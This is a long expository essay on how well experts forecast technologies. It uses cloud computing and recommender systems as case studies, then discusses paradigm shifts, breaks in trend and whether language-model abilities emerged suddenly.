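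Training can make AI-generated research ideas less alike. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to explore unfamiliar approaches. After training, its proposals covered a wider range of research styles, equivalent to about 1.4 more categories out of seven, but they were only proposals, not research results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that an idea's rated novelty poorly predicts whether it will hold up, and that finding out requires expensive work. It also notes that if many scientists consult the same models, each may receive ideas that look original while the field explores less.

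Competition could lead firms to explore less widely even if AI becomes very good at combining distant ideas. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, a firm that combines distant ideas takes a bigger risk for a bigger reward, which lasts until a rival's invention replaces its own. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms explore more widely at first. But it also helps their rivals, so each reward lasts for less time. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may prefer small, safe improvements. This theoretical result holds only under certain assumptions, and nobody has yet observed the turning point.

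Weitzman's bottleneck suggests where AI is likely to speed up invention first. In mathematics and software, where computers can check the answers, AI can generate thousands of candidates and discard the failures with little effort. A new drug still has to go through trials that take months or years to show how it affects patients. AI can help researchers choose better drugs to test, but anyone who expects medicine to advance as fast as software needs a reason to think the trials will speed up too.

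## Cloud computing and recommender systems as test cases

An informed person might foresee a good deal in a particular case, even if combinations of technologies regularly open unplanned fields. Cloud computing and recommender systems can be used to test this, because computer scientists wrote forecasts of each one decades in advance. Those forecasts can be scored separately on the idea, its date, the form it took, the fields it opened and its social effects.

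### Computing as a utility

Cloud computing means renting processing power and storage over a network instead of owning the machines. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described the idea at MIT in 1961. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes his suggestion that computing might be "organized as a public utility just as the telephone system is", with subscribers paying only for the capacity they used. He added that some subscribers might offer services to others, as thousands of software companies now do from rented servers.

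The idea of a computing utility predates McCarthy. Markova, Semerikov and Stryuk (2018), in *The cloud technologies of learning*, trace it to a 1959 article by Alan Mann. Mann reasoned that large systems process each item more cheaply than small ones, and that firms running separate systems would duplicate one another's work. He also recognized the main threat to the utility, which was that personal machines might become good enough to make it unnecessary.

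In 1966 the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published the book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. He examined nine early systems and worried about privacy, unemployment and political control. A reviewer, the mathematician Merrill Flood, replied that these dangers might never materialise if governments, businesses and subscribers reached an agreement.

Martin Greenberger, a professor at MIT, made the most specific forecast in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964). He wrote that an online computing service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in his day. If private companies ran the industry, he expected one or two giants to dominate it, and his candidates included computer makers, telephone companies and big computer users. Amazon, a retailer, belonged to the last group. Greenberger also expected home shopping, credit checks at the till and automated stock trading. He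 was much too hopeful about the effects, since he thought computerised control of credit could bring the United States close to stabilising its economy.

Forecasts of the date were badly wrong. They relied on *time-sharing*, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* quotes the economist Manley Irwin, who in 1966 expected data centres to sell computing power to the general public within a decade. General Electric's managers thought a company with its own computer would become as rare as one with its own power station. General Electric projected that 75% of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970, but it sold most of its computer business that year.

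One reason was the cost of telephone lines, which made time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the computer. Meanwhile, integrated circuits cut the cost of computing power about a hundredfold between 1965 and 1975, so customers had less reason to share a machine. Time-sharing remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s. The personal computer then made it obsolete, according to *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008), so Mann had been right about the threat.

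This history shows that faster progress in one component can delay a technology that combines several. Renting computing power makes financial sense when communication is cheap relative to computing. In the 1970s computing became cheap first, so rapid progress in chips delayed the computer utility. Its arrival date depended on the ratio between the two prices, so a forecaster with an excellent curve for the price of chips would still have needed one for the price of data lines.

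By the time conditions were right for computing to become a utility, many experts had stopped believing it would. In 2005, the writer Nicholas Carr published an article arguing that the change was bound to happen. He recalls on his blog, Rough Type, that many big technology companies and their customers considered the idea laughable. Amazon began selling computing as a utility in 2006.

### What Amazon put together

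Amazon's server-rental service needed *virtualisation* as well as time-sharing and fast networks. Virtualisation software makes one physical machine behave like several separate ones, so that strangers can share it without interfering with each other. IBM had this on its mainframes in the 1960s, but it became practical on cheap standard servers only around 2000. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, built the service on Xen, a free virtualisation program.

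The fourth prerequisite was the skill to run enormous data centres. *Above the Clouds*, by Armbrust, Fox and colleagues at Berkeley (2009), treats building such centres as the key step. Web companies had built them for their own use, and could buy hardware, network capacity and power for between a fifth and a seventh of what a medium-sized centre paid. They had also written the software to manage tens of thousands of machines. Nobody in the 1960s could have foreseen that a bookseller would have this expertise to spare, although Greenberger came surprisingly close.

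Amazon opened its storage service, S3, in March 2006 and its server-rental service, EC2, that August. A customer with a credit card could rent a server for ten cents an hour, without a contract, and have it running within five minutes. The commercial terms mattered as much as the engineering. Intel had tried to sell computing in 2000 and 2001, but customers had to negotiate a contract and commit for longer periods, and the business failed.

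Armbrust and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a website that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner has to keep enough machines for the peak, while a renter can add and drop them as demand changes:

owner: 500 servers × 24 hours = 12,000 server-hours a day

renter: 300 servers × 24 hours = 7,200 server-hours a day

*Elasticity* is the ability to rent more or fewer servers as needed. Renting saves money if an hour of rented time costs less than 1.67 times an hour of owned time. At ten cents an hour, the renter pays $720 a day, so owning is cheaper only if it costs less than six cents per server-hour.

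When many machines can share a job, elasticity also lets users finish it sooner at no extra cost, because a thousand servers for one hour cost the same as one server for a thousand hours. An engineer at *The Washington Post* used 200 rented servers to convert 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel records into a readable form within nine hours of their release. The job took 1,407 server-hours, or about $141 at ten cents an hour.

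### What grew on rented servers

Start-ups gained the most at first. When Animoto, which makes videos from people's photographs, became popular on Facebook in 2008, it went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days, according to Armbrust and colleagues. (AWS's account says fewer than 100 to 3,400 in a week.) No young company could have bought and installed machines that fast. Cloud computing also affected investors. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in 2018 that venture capitalists had begun giving small sums to many more start-ups, with little supervision, and dropping those that did poorly. This favoured ideas that a company could test quickly and cheaply, such as apps, over complicated technologies with expensive first experiments.

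Three years after Amazon launched its EC2 cloud service, Armbrust and colleagues had "yet to see fundamentally new types of applications" and expected existing kinds to grow. Their list of promising uses included mobile services and business analytics but not training AI models, which became one of the most important uses. AWS now writes that EC2 handles AI work "at a scale no one anticipated in 2006". In 2019 OpenAI, which had no giant data centres of its own, took a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft and agreed to train its models on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic made a similar arrangement with Amazon in 2023.

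AI training does not depend much on elasticity, the feature that first made the cloud attractive. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. If the website in the example needed 300 servers at every hour, the owner and the renter would both use 7,200 server-hours a day. The laboratories wanted the cloud companies' scale, capital and experience with huge data centres, all of which existed because other customers had wanted elasticity. This makes the connection between the cloud and AI hard to foresee, even for someone who understood the cloud's economics and engineering.

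Experts disagreed from the beginning about how many companies would control the industry. In a paper given in 1970, McCarthy (1972) argued that shared computing was "not a natural monopoly", because service bureaus could compete across the whole country. He thought the main danger was that companies would keep programs and files to themselves, and he wanted different firms to own the programs and the machines. Greenberger expected very large companies, as did Armbrust and colleagues, who predicted a "handful" of providers. A few large companies do now dominate the market, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together holding a little over 60% of it in Synergy Research Group's estimates for 2025. McCarthy was wrong about this outcome but right about the danger, since the cost of moving programs and data is one reason customers stay with their provider.

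### From shared mail to the Netflix Prize

McCarthy's 1970 paper also contains an early description of recommender systems, which predict what a person will like. He imagined homes with terminals connected to all the world's books and newspapers. Readers would need help choosing what to read, so "reading advisers" would generate lists for each of them from a profile of their interests. In 2000, McCarthy added footnotes to the paper marking what had come true, and next to the reading advisers he wrote "All this has happened".

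The first working recommender system, Tapestry, came from the research centre Xerox PARC in 1992. It let people attach notes to emails and documents, and their colleagues could then ask for, say, everything a particular person had marked as excellent. Its designers named this *collaborative filtering*. It worked only among people who knew whose opinion to trust. In 1994, researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota removed that limit with GroupLens, which they built for an internet discussion network. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the program predicted each reader's ratings from those of strangers who had agreed with them in the past.

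Comparing every customer with every other one becomes expensive when there are millions. Amazon's engineers compared products instead, in a method that the company introduced in 1998 and described publicly in 2003. A common measure of similarity is:

similarity of A and B = buyers of both ÷ √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

If 100 people bought A, 400 bought B and 80 bought both, the similarity is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4. Amazon could calculate these figures in advance and look them up while a customer was browsing.

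In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could make its predictions 10% more accurate. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. That sounds like a lot, but a full table with a cell for every customer and film would have had 8.5 billion cells, so nearly 99% of it was empty. The most influential method for filling the gaps was *matrix factorisation*. It describes each customer *u* by a short list of numbers, *p*, and each film *i* by another, *q*:

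predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i

Here *μ* is the overall average rating, *b_u* adjusts for generous or harsh customers, and *b_i* adjusts for films that most people like or dislike. The last term multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the squared errors on the known ratings. It also penalises large numbers so that it does not simply memorise the data.

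Suppose that *μ* is 3.5, that *b_u* and *b_i* are zero, and that each list has two numbers:

| | Romance (1.0, −0.2) | War film (−0.5, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (1.2, −0.5) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Ben (−0.4, 1.0) | 2.9 | 4.7 |

Ana's predicted rating for the romance is 3.5 + 1.2 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × (−0.2), or 4.8. Nobody specifies that the first number relates to romance and the second to war. The computer finds whatever numbers best predict the ratings.

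The best team had improved on Netflix's own system by 8.4% after one year and 9.4% after two. A merger of three rival teams won in 2009 with an improvement of 10.06%, cutting the typical error from 0.95 stars to 0.86. Netflix never put the winning combination of models into service because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, although it did use matrix factorisation from an earlier stage of the contest. It was also moving from posting discs to streaming, where it could observe what customers did instead of asking them for ratings. Two computer scientists showed that they could identify some of the contest's anonymous customers by comparing their ratings with public film reviews, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a lawsuit over privacy.

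### Feeds, creators and processors

Over the following decade, companies replaced these formulas with neural networks, which can take in far more information. YouTube's engineers described theirs in 2016. One network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and another ranks them by how long the viewer will probably watch. Social networks do something similar with posts. In simplified form, the ranking score of a post is:

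score = sum over actions of (weight of action × predicted chance that the user takes it)

After a 2018 redesign, Facebook's feed gave a "like" a weight of 1 and a substantial comment a weight of 30, according to internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021. With these weights, a pleasant photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment would score 0.5. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment would score 1.25 and appear higher in the feed. The feed could therefore favour arguments even if nobody at Facebook intended it to.

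Feeds that show people posts by strangers let an amateur reach millions of people. YouTube began sharing advertising revenue with ordinary uploaders in 2007, and making videos for such feeds has since become an occupation. McCarthy partly foresaw this when he wrote that a high-school student could compete with *The New Yorker*, given enough talent and some attention from reviewers. But a company that recommends strangers' posts also has to decide which ones not to show. By the end of 2018 Facebook had about 15,000 people reviewing content, a job that hardly existed when GroupLens started.

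McCarthy's least accurate prediction was about who would pay. He expected readers to pay a small price for each item, and thought that intrusive advertising would disappear because readers would have programs to screen it out. In a footnote from 2000, he concedes that this "hasn't really happened yet". Instead, advertisers pay for most feeds, so the companies that run them have a reason to maximise the time people spend there. Nothing in matrix factorisation or neural networks requires this, and an adviser hired by the reader could use the same mathematics. This is strong evidence for social shaping, because the technology arrived much as McCarthy described it but a different business model led to a different use.

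Hardware bought for recommender systems also contributed to AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, explained why it had bought so many advanced processors in 2022. Meta was losing viewers to TikTok and needed the chips to recommend short videos. Zuckerberg did not want to fall behind again, so he ordered twice as many as the videos required. He had not predicted language models, but he expected that some other use for the chips would emerge. When companies raced to build language models in the following years, Meta already had many of the processors it needed.

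### Did feeds polarise their users?

McCarthy thought his information system would make the public harder to fool. He expected readers to "converge on considered positions more quickly" if they could call up a reply to any controversial article. In 1996 the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson warned instead that people who could filter what they read might split into narrow communities, which they called "cyberbalkans". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the political side of this argument in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser gave it its popular name, the *filter bubble*, in 2011.

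The mechanism is plausible, and *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings together polarised an audience. It is harder to establish whether real feeds polarise their users. The largest tests took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users for about three months. One experiment, with more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Another cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of its 23,000 participants. Others removed reshared posts or political advertisements. People saw noticeably different posts, and those with chronological feeds spent much less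 time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation.

These results have two weaknesses. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison may have shown less misinformation than usual. Participants had also used the algorithm for years before it was switched off.

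*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second problem. In 2023 the researchers assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had already been using the ranked feed and others had not, so the team could test switching it on as well as off. Switching it on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had little effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their chronological feeds because people kept following them. This is path dependence on a small scale, and it could explain why Meta's experiments found no effect. But the shift was towards one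 side, whereas the filter-bubble theory predicts that each side will move further from the other. The researchers also detected no effect on which party people identified with.

Two further experiments changed what the ranking promotes without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that rearrange posts before the user sees them. Both measured polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100, as the gap between people's scores for their own party and the other. In 2025 Piccardi and colleagues reported that moving hostile political posts down people's X feeds for ten days narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some moved constructive posts up, one added reliable news, and others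 inserted political posts that would appeal to both parties or defy stereotypes about them.

| Change to the feed | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first (Meta, 2020) | 3 months | No detectable effect on polarisation |
| A third fewer like-minded posts (Meta, 2020) | 3 months | No detectable effect; larger than about 0.12 standard deviations unlikely |
| Ranking switched on (X, 2023) | 7 weeks | 4.7 points more likely to share Republican priorities |
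| Hostile posts moved down (X, 2024) | 10 days | Gap between parties 2.1 points smaller |
| Five alternative rankings (three platforms, 2024–25) | 6 months | Gap 1.5 points smaller; polarisation index 0.027 standard deviations lower |

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to the 49th. It is also less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Meta's experiment on like-minded posts could rule out, so the older and newer results do not contradict each other. The finding is a little fragile because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If none of them had changed, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would still be about 40%. The finding is more credible because all five algorithms had effects in the same direction and the result resembles Piccardi's.

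The gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so Stray and colleagues reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. But more than half of those four decades had passed before Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, so feeds cannot have caused the early part of the rise. The experiments also give little reason to think that feeds caused most of the rest. The filter-bubble forecast therefore looks right only in a weak version, in which ranking shifts attitudes slightly.

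Experiments on individuals could still miss the most important effect. If feeds reward anger and so make politicians and journalists angrier, this affects the control group too, and comparing it with the treatment group would not reveal the change. Partly for this reason, and partly because their extension did not work on phones, Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect than theirs did. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect of a platform-wide change.

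On X, people spent 0.32 minutes a day longer with the alternative rankings, although they spent less time on Facebook and Reddit. This finding bears more directly on determinism, because if competition had already forced every platform to adopt the design that holds attention best, any change should have reduced the time people spent there. The increase is small, but it suggests that X had some room to choose. However, users were slightly less happy with their experience under the new rankings.

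### Expected fields that stayed small

Cloud computing and recommender systems are biased examples, because anyone looking for surprising technologies will pick ones that succeeded. Suppose experts consider a hundred new fields promising and five become large. A historian who studies only those five will find unplanned industries and social changes in every one, and may conclude that promising fields usually transform the world. The true rate is one in twenty, but estimating it requires studying the other ninety-five as well, which few people write about.

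Grid computing was one of the disappointments. *Research Challenges and Prospective Business Impacts of Cloud Computing* (2020) quotes Ian Foster's 1998 definition of a grid as a system that provides "dependable, consistent, pervasive, and inexpensive access to high-end computational capabilities". The definition also fits Amazon's service quite well. But grids pooled machines that belonged to many institutions, which had to agree on who could use them and for what, while Amazon owned all its machines and needed only a customer's credit card number. Grids remained mostly a tool for scientists, including the physicists who analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider.

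At the time, even experts found the grid and the cloud hard to tell apart. In Burgess's *The Cloud Minders*, a professor of network administration lists both among the "mirages" of distributed computing and says he is unimpressed by the technology. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, complained in 2008 that when people call something inevitable, it is probably "a set of businesses campaigning to make it true". He may have been right about the campaign, but the cloud did succeed.

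In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and two colleagues forecast a *semantic web*. Website owners would label their information in a form that computers could process, and software agents would then do errands such as finding a nearby clinic that accepted a patient's insurance and had a free appointment. Labelling took work, and it brought an owner little benefit until many others had done the same. Search engines now use such labels for prices and recipes, but the agents never arrived in the form they described. Language models can now do many of these errands using ordinary web pages, so the forecast was roughly right about what people would want but wrong about the method.

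Selection bias matters less for some questions about AI than for others. Successful technologies are a poor guide to whether a promising new one will succeed. But AI is already widely used, so it is fair to compare it with other widely used technologies and to expect that it too will have unplanned effects. The bias is a problem again when someone cites the cloud's success as evidence that a particular next step, such as fully automated companies, is likely to work.

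### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters are also remembered selectively. People still quote McCarthy's speech because it came true, while few remember General Electric's projections. McCarthy himself claimed "quite a few prophet points" for his 1970 paper. Vague terms also make it easier to count a forecast as correct. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* (2017) finds that nobody ever settled on a precise definition of "computer utility" and questions whether a true one has ever existed. McCarthy had imagined simple terminals connected to a powerful shared machine and did not foresee the personal computer. Someone who insisted on those details could mark his forecast wrong, but in the table, a prediction counts as correct if its main point came true.

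| Part of the history | Predicted? | By whom, and how early |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: idea | Yes | Mann in 1959 and McCarthy in 1961, 47 and 45 years before Amazon's launch |
| Cloud: date | Mostly not | Irwin expected it by 1976, thirty years too soon; Greenberger's "by 2000" was closest |
| Cloud: form | Partly | Greenberger foresaw a few giants, including big computer users, 42 years ahead; McCarthy expected open competition |
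| Cloud: fields opened | Partly | Greenberger foresaw online shopping and electronic payment; Armbrust and colleagues did not list AI training even in 2009 |
| Cloud: social effects | Partly | Parkhill raised privacy in 1966; Greenberger's hope of a stable economy failed |
| Recommenders: idea | Yes | McCarthy in 1970, 22 years before Tapestry |
| Recommenders: date | No | McCarthy expected affordable home terminals by about 1975 |
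| Recommenders: form | Mostly not | McCarthy expected readers to pay for each item and to escape advertising |
| Recommenders: fields opened | Partly | McCarthy foresaw amateurs competing with magazines, but not mass content moderation or processors for language models |
| Recommenders: social effects | Experts disagreed | McCarthy expected agreement in 1970, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson feared division in 1996; measured effects are small |

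## Paradigm shifts and breaks in trend

Within about twenty years, engineers building recommender systems moved from comparing readers' ratings to matrix factorisation and then to neural networks, while the goal stayed the same. People often call such a change of method a paradigm shift. These shifts make forecasting harder, because a curve fitted to one method may predict the next one poorly. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who meant something more specific by it.

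### Kuhn's revolutions and Dosi's trajectories

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that researchers in a mature science spend most of their time on *normal science*, working within a shared paradigm. A paradigm is a set of theories, instruments and admired solutions from which researchers learn which problems to attempt and what a good answer looks like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he compared their work to solving crosswords, because they expect each puzzle to have an answer of a familiar kind. When a result does not fit the paradigm, they usually ignore it or explain it away. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, rival ideas compete, and the field may adopt a new one.

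Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. But metals gained weight when they burned, and some chemists even suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier concluded that the metal was taking something from the air, which he named oxygen. His theory explained the weight gain, but it couldn't explain why metals resemble one another. The old theory had attributed this resemblance to the phlogiston they all contained. Philosophers call this kind of lost explanation *Kuhn-loss*.

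Kuhn thought that revolutions leave a science better at solving puzzles overall. He denied that anomalies dictate which new paradigm wins, since no rule determines how much weight each solved puzzle should get. That leaves some room for social shaping, although he rejected the view that politics settles scientific disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* notes that philosophers still disagree about whether any revolution has strictly fitted his description.

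The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea of a paradigm to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). A technological paradigm includes the problems engineers consider worth solving, the scientific principles they use and their picture of what customers want. Together these steer their work in a particular direction, which Dosi called a *trajectory*. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, give the example of electronics. Makers of vacuum tubes worked on heat loss and on keeping the vacuum. With transistors, heat mattered less and size mattered much more, so the shift changed what counted as an improvement.

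Engineers can use a technology's trajectory to see roughly where it is going. Dosi and Nelson deny that the trajectory also provides reliable odds on when the technology will get there or what that will cost. It is even less useful for predicting the next paradigm, and STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* points out that Dosi offered no model for predicting a specific one.

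The analogy with science has several limits. People can replace a technology before it fails. Propeller aircraft were still improving quickly in the 1930s when a few engineers turned to jets, because theory showed that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound. The historian Edward Constant called this a *presumptive anomaly*, a failure that engineers predict before it occurs. Propellers also remain in use on short routes, whereas in Kuhn's account a mature science has one paradigm at a time. *Technological paradigms revisited* (Peine, 2006) adds that the analogy becomes harder to sustain as technologies grow more complex and depend more on science.

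Kuhn also held that theories from different paradigms are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. Engineers, by contrast, can often compare a vacuum tube with a transistor on cost or speed, even if tube makers cared more about other things. Drawing a single trend line through several paradigms requires some such measure.

### How S-curves add up to a trend

Each method tends to follow an S-curve. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* describes how growth reinforces itself until it meets a constraint, then resumes when somebody removes it. The performance record for a technology follows whichever method is best at the time. A new method usually starts worse than the old one and overtakes it as the old one slows, so the record keeps rising without a gap.

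The record energy of particle accelerators has climbed fairly smoothly, although *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) attributes the rise mainly to a succession of new kinds of machine, not to refinement of existing ones. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports the same pattern more widely, finding that individual technologies improve exponentially over long periods, though short stretches of data can look like S-curves.

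A trend that looks smooth over a century can still mislead forecasters for years at a time. Suppose that each method improves performance tenfold in ten years and then stalls. If each replacement arrives as soon as the previous method stalls, performance grows by 26% a year. If every replacement is five years late, the long-run rate falls to 17%, but a logarithmic chart of the whole century still shows a fairly straight line. A forecaster who extends the tenfold trend from the start of a stall will expect performance to triple in five years, but it will not grow at all. The stalls may also be irregular. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that innovations vary so much in size and speed that their timing around the trend will look almost random.

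### How often trends break

Technological progress sometimes jumps well ahead of its earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts has made the largest attempt to count such jumps, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it substantially updated in 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the results for 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the jump represented. They counted a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump unmistakable.

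Ten events were clear breaks in trend, each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another 53 were smaller or less clear-cut. The ten include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, intercontinental missiles and nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to more than five thousand years of progress at the earlier percentage rate of growth.

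The size of a jump depends on which trend the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and by that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

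Several of the jumps were foreseeable. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gradually got faster and flew farther over the next sixteen years, but they did not affect the Atlantic speed record until they had the range to cross the ocean. The first crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's.

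About a third (32%) of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust break. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so Grace treats the figure as an upper bound. To try to avoid this bias, *a prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It counts 12 that had a big discontinuity, of which about four, at a guess, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These are one person's judgments, based mostly on encyclopedia entries, but around 10% is a more reasonable starting point than 32%.

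In AI Impacts' sample, the average trend had a large break about once in a thousand years, which gives any one trend a 1% chance per decade. If a forecaster follows fifty independent trends, there is a 39% chance that at least one will break within a decade. This is decent support for expecting some trend to break, but very little for expecting a particular one to. Grace also noticed that growth rates changed sharply in 15 trends, and that in 14 of them at least one such change came with a discontinuity. A discontinuity may therefore signal faster progress to come, although she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

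### AI's own shifts

The first AI programs worked by applying rules that people had written to symbols such as words or chess positions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of this approach, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expected the approach to stall, and on most tasks it did. Chess, a favoured test of the approach, was an exception, since programs that searched through possible moves kept improving for decades. Grace found that trend so smooth that a 2008 data point four years ahead of it stands out.

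Statistical learning replaced many hand-written rules with patterns estimated from data. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM adopted it for speech recognition in the 1970s, against the advice of many linguists. Error rates on shared tests then fell gradually, but for telephone conversations they had nearly levelled off by the late 2000s. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft used a deep neural network (a network with many layers) to cut the error rate on one such test from 27.4% to 18.5%.

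Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio expected neural networks to succeed and worked on them through years when few colleagues were interested. Most of the field changed its mind after the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The best program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, against 5.1% for the better human annotator, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The best rate fell to 25.8% in 2011, and a deep network called AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012.

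The image-recognition error had fallen by 2.4 points in one year and fell by 9.4 points the next, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the lead at four years if the trend is linear in the logarithm of the error and six if it is linear in the reciprocal. None of these estimates passes the ten-year test. But the earlier trend consisted of only two contests, and three to six years is a large miss for anyone forecasting a date. Many people still doubted that the shift was real after the contest. One reader of Astral Codex Ten recalls dropping out of a doctoral programme in AI in 2016 because he or she thought deep learning was a fad.

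The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, produced an even smaller jump in benchmark scores at first. It beat the best earlier systems for translating English into German by about two points on a hundred-point scale. Its greater advantage was processing a whole passage in parallel, which let developers train much larger models. Few people foresaw the consequences. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as the models, their data and their computing power grew.

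OpenAI's GPT-3 followed that year with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the largest earlier language model, which was only a few months old. *A prior for technological discontinuities* suggested that this may have been a break in the trend. A reader replied that GPT-3 continued a pattern OpenAI had already measured, and that any jump was in how much the company was willing to spend. Another pointed out that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still improve abruptly at something more important, such as writing code.

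Reasoning models had a clear precursor in the 2022 finding that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. Reasoning models produced the bend in Epoch AI's index rather than a jump. Agents arrived later than enthusiasts had hoped. In 2023 many people tried AutoGPT, a program that let a language model set its own subtasks, and watched it get stuck in loops. Coding agents became widely useful in 2025, after METR's time horizon had been rising for years.

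### Did abilities emerge suddenly?

For a while, the evidence that language models gained abilities in jumps seemed good. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities *emergent* because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

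Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently, then:

chance of a correct answer = *p*^10

If a model must get ten independent steps right to pass a task, raising its accuracy on each step from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99% raises its score from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping.

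Later work supported the middle position that scoring rules explain many of the jumps but not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that training small models on examples of a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, they could use this to predict whether a model with up to four times the computing power would have the ability. Even where scoring rules explain a jump, a user who needs the whole answer to be right still experiences it.

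### Do language models need replacing?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have debated whether the current paradigm can lead to advanced AI. LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds alternatives, thinks that systems trained mainly on text lack an adequate model of the physical world. The psychologist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research.

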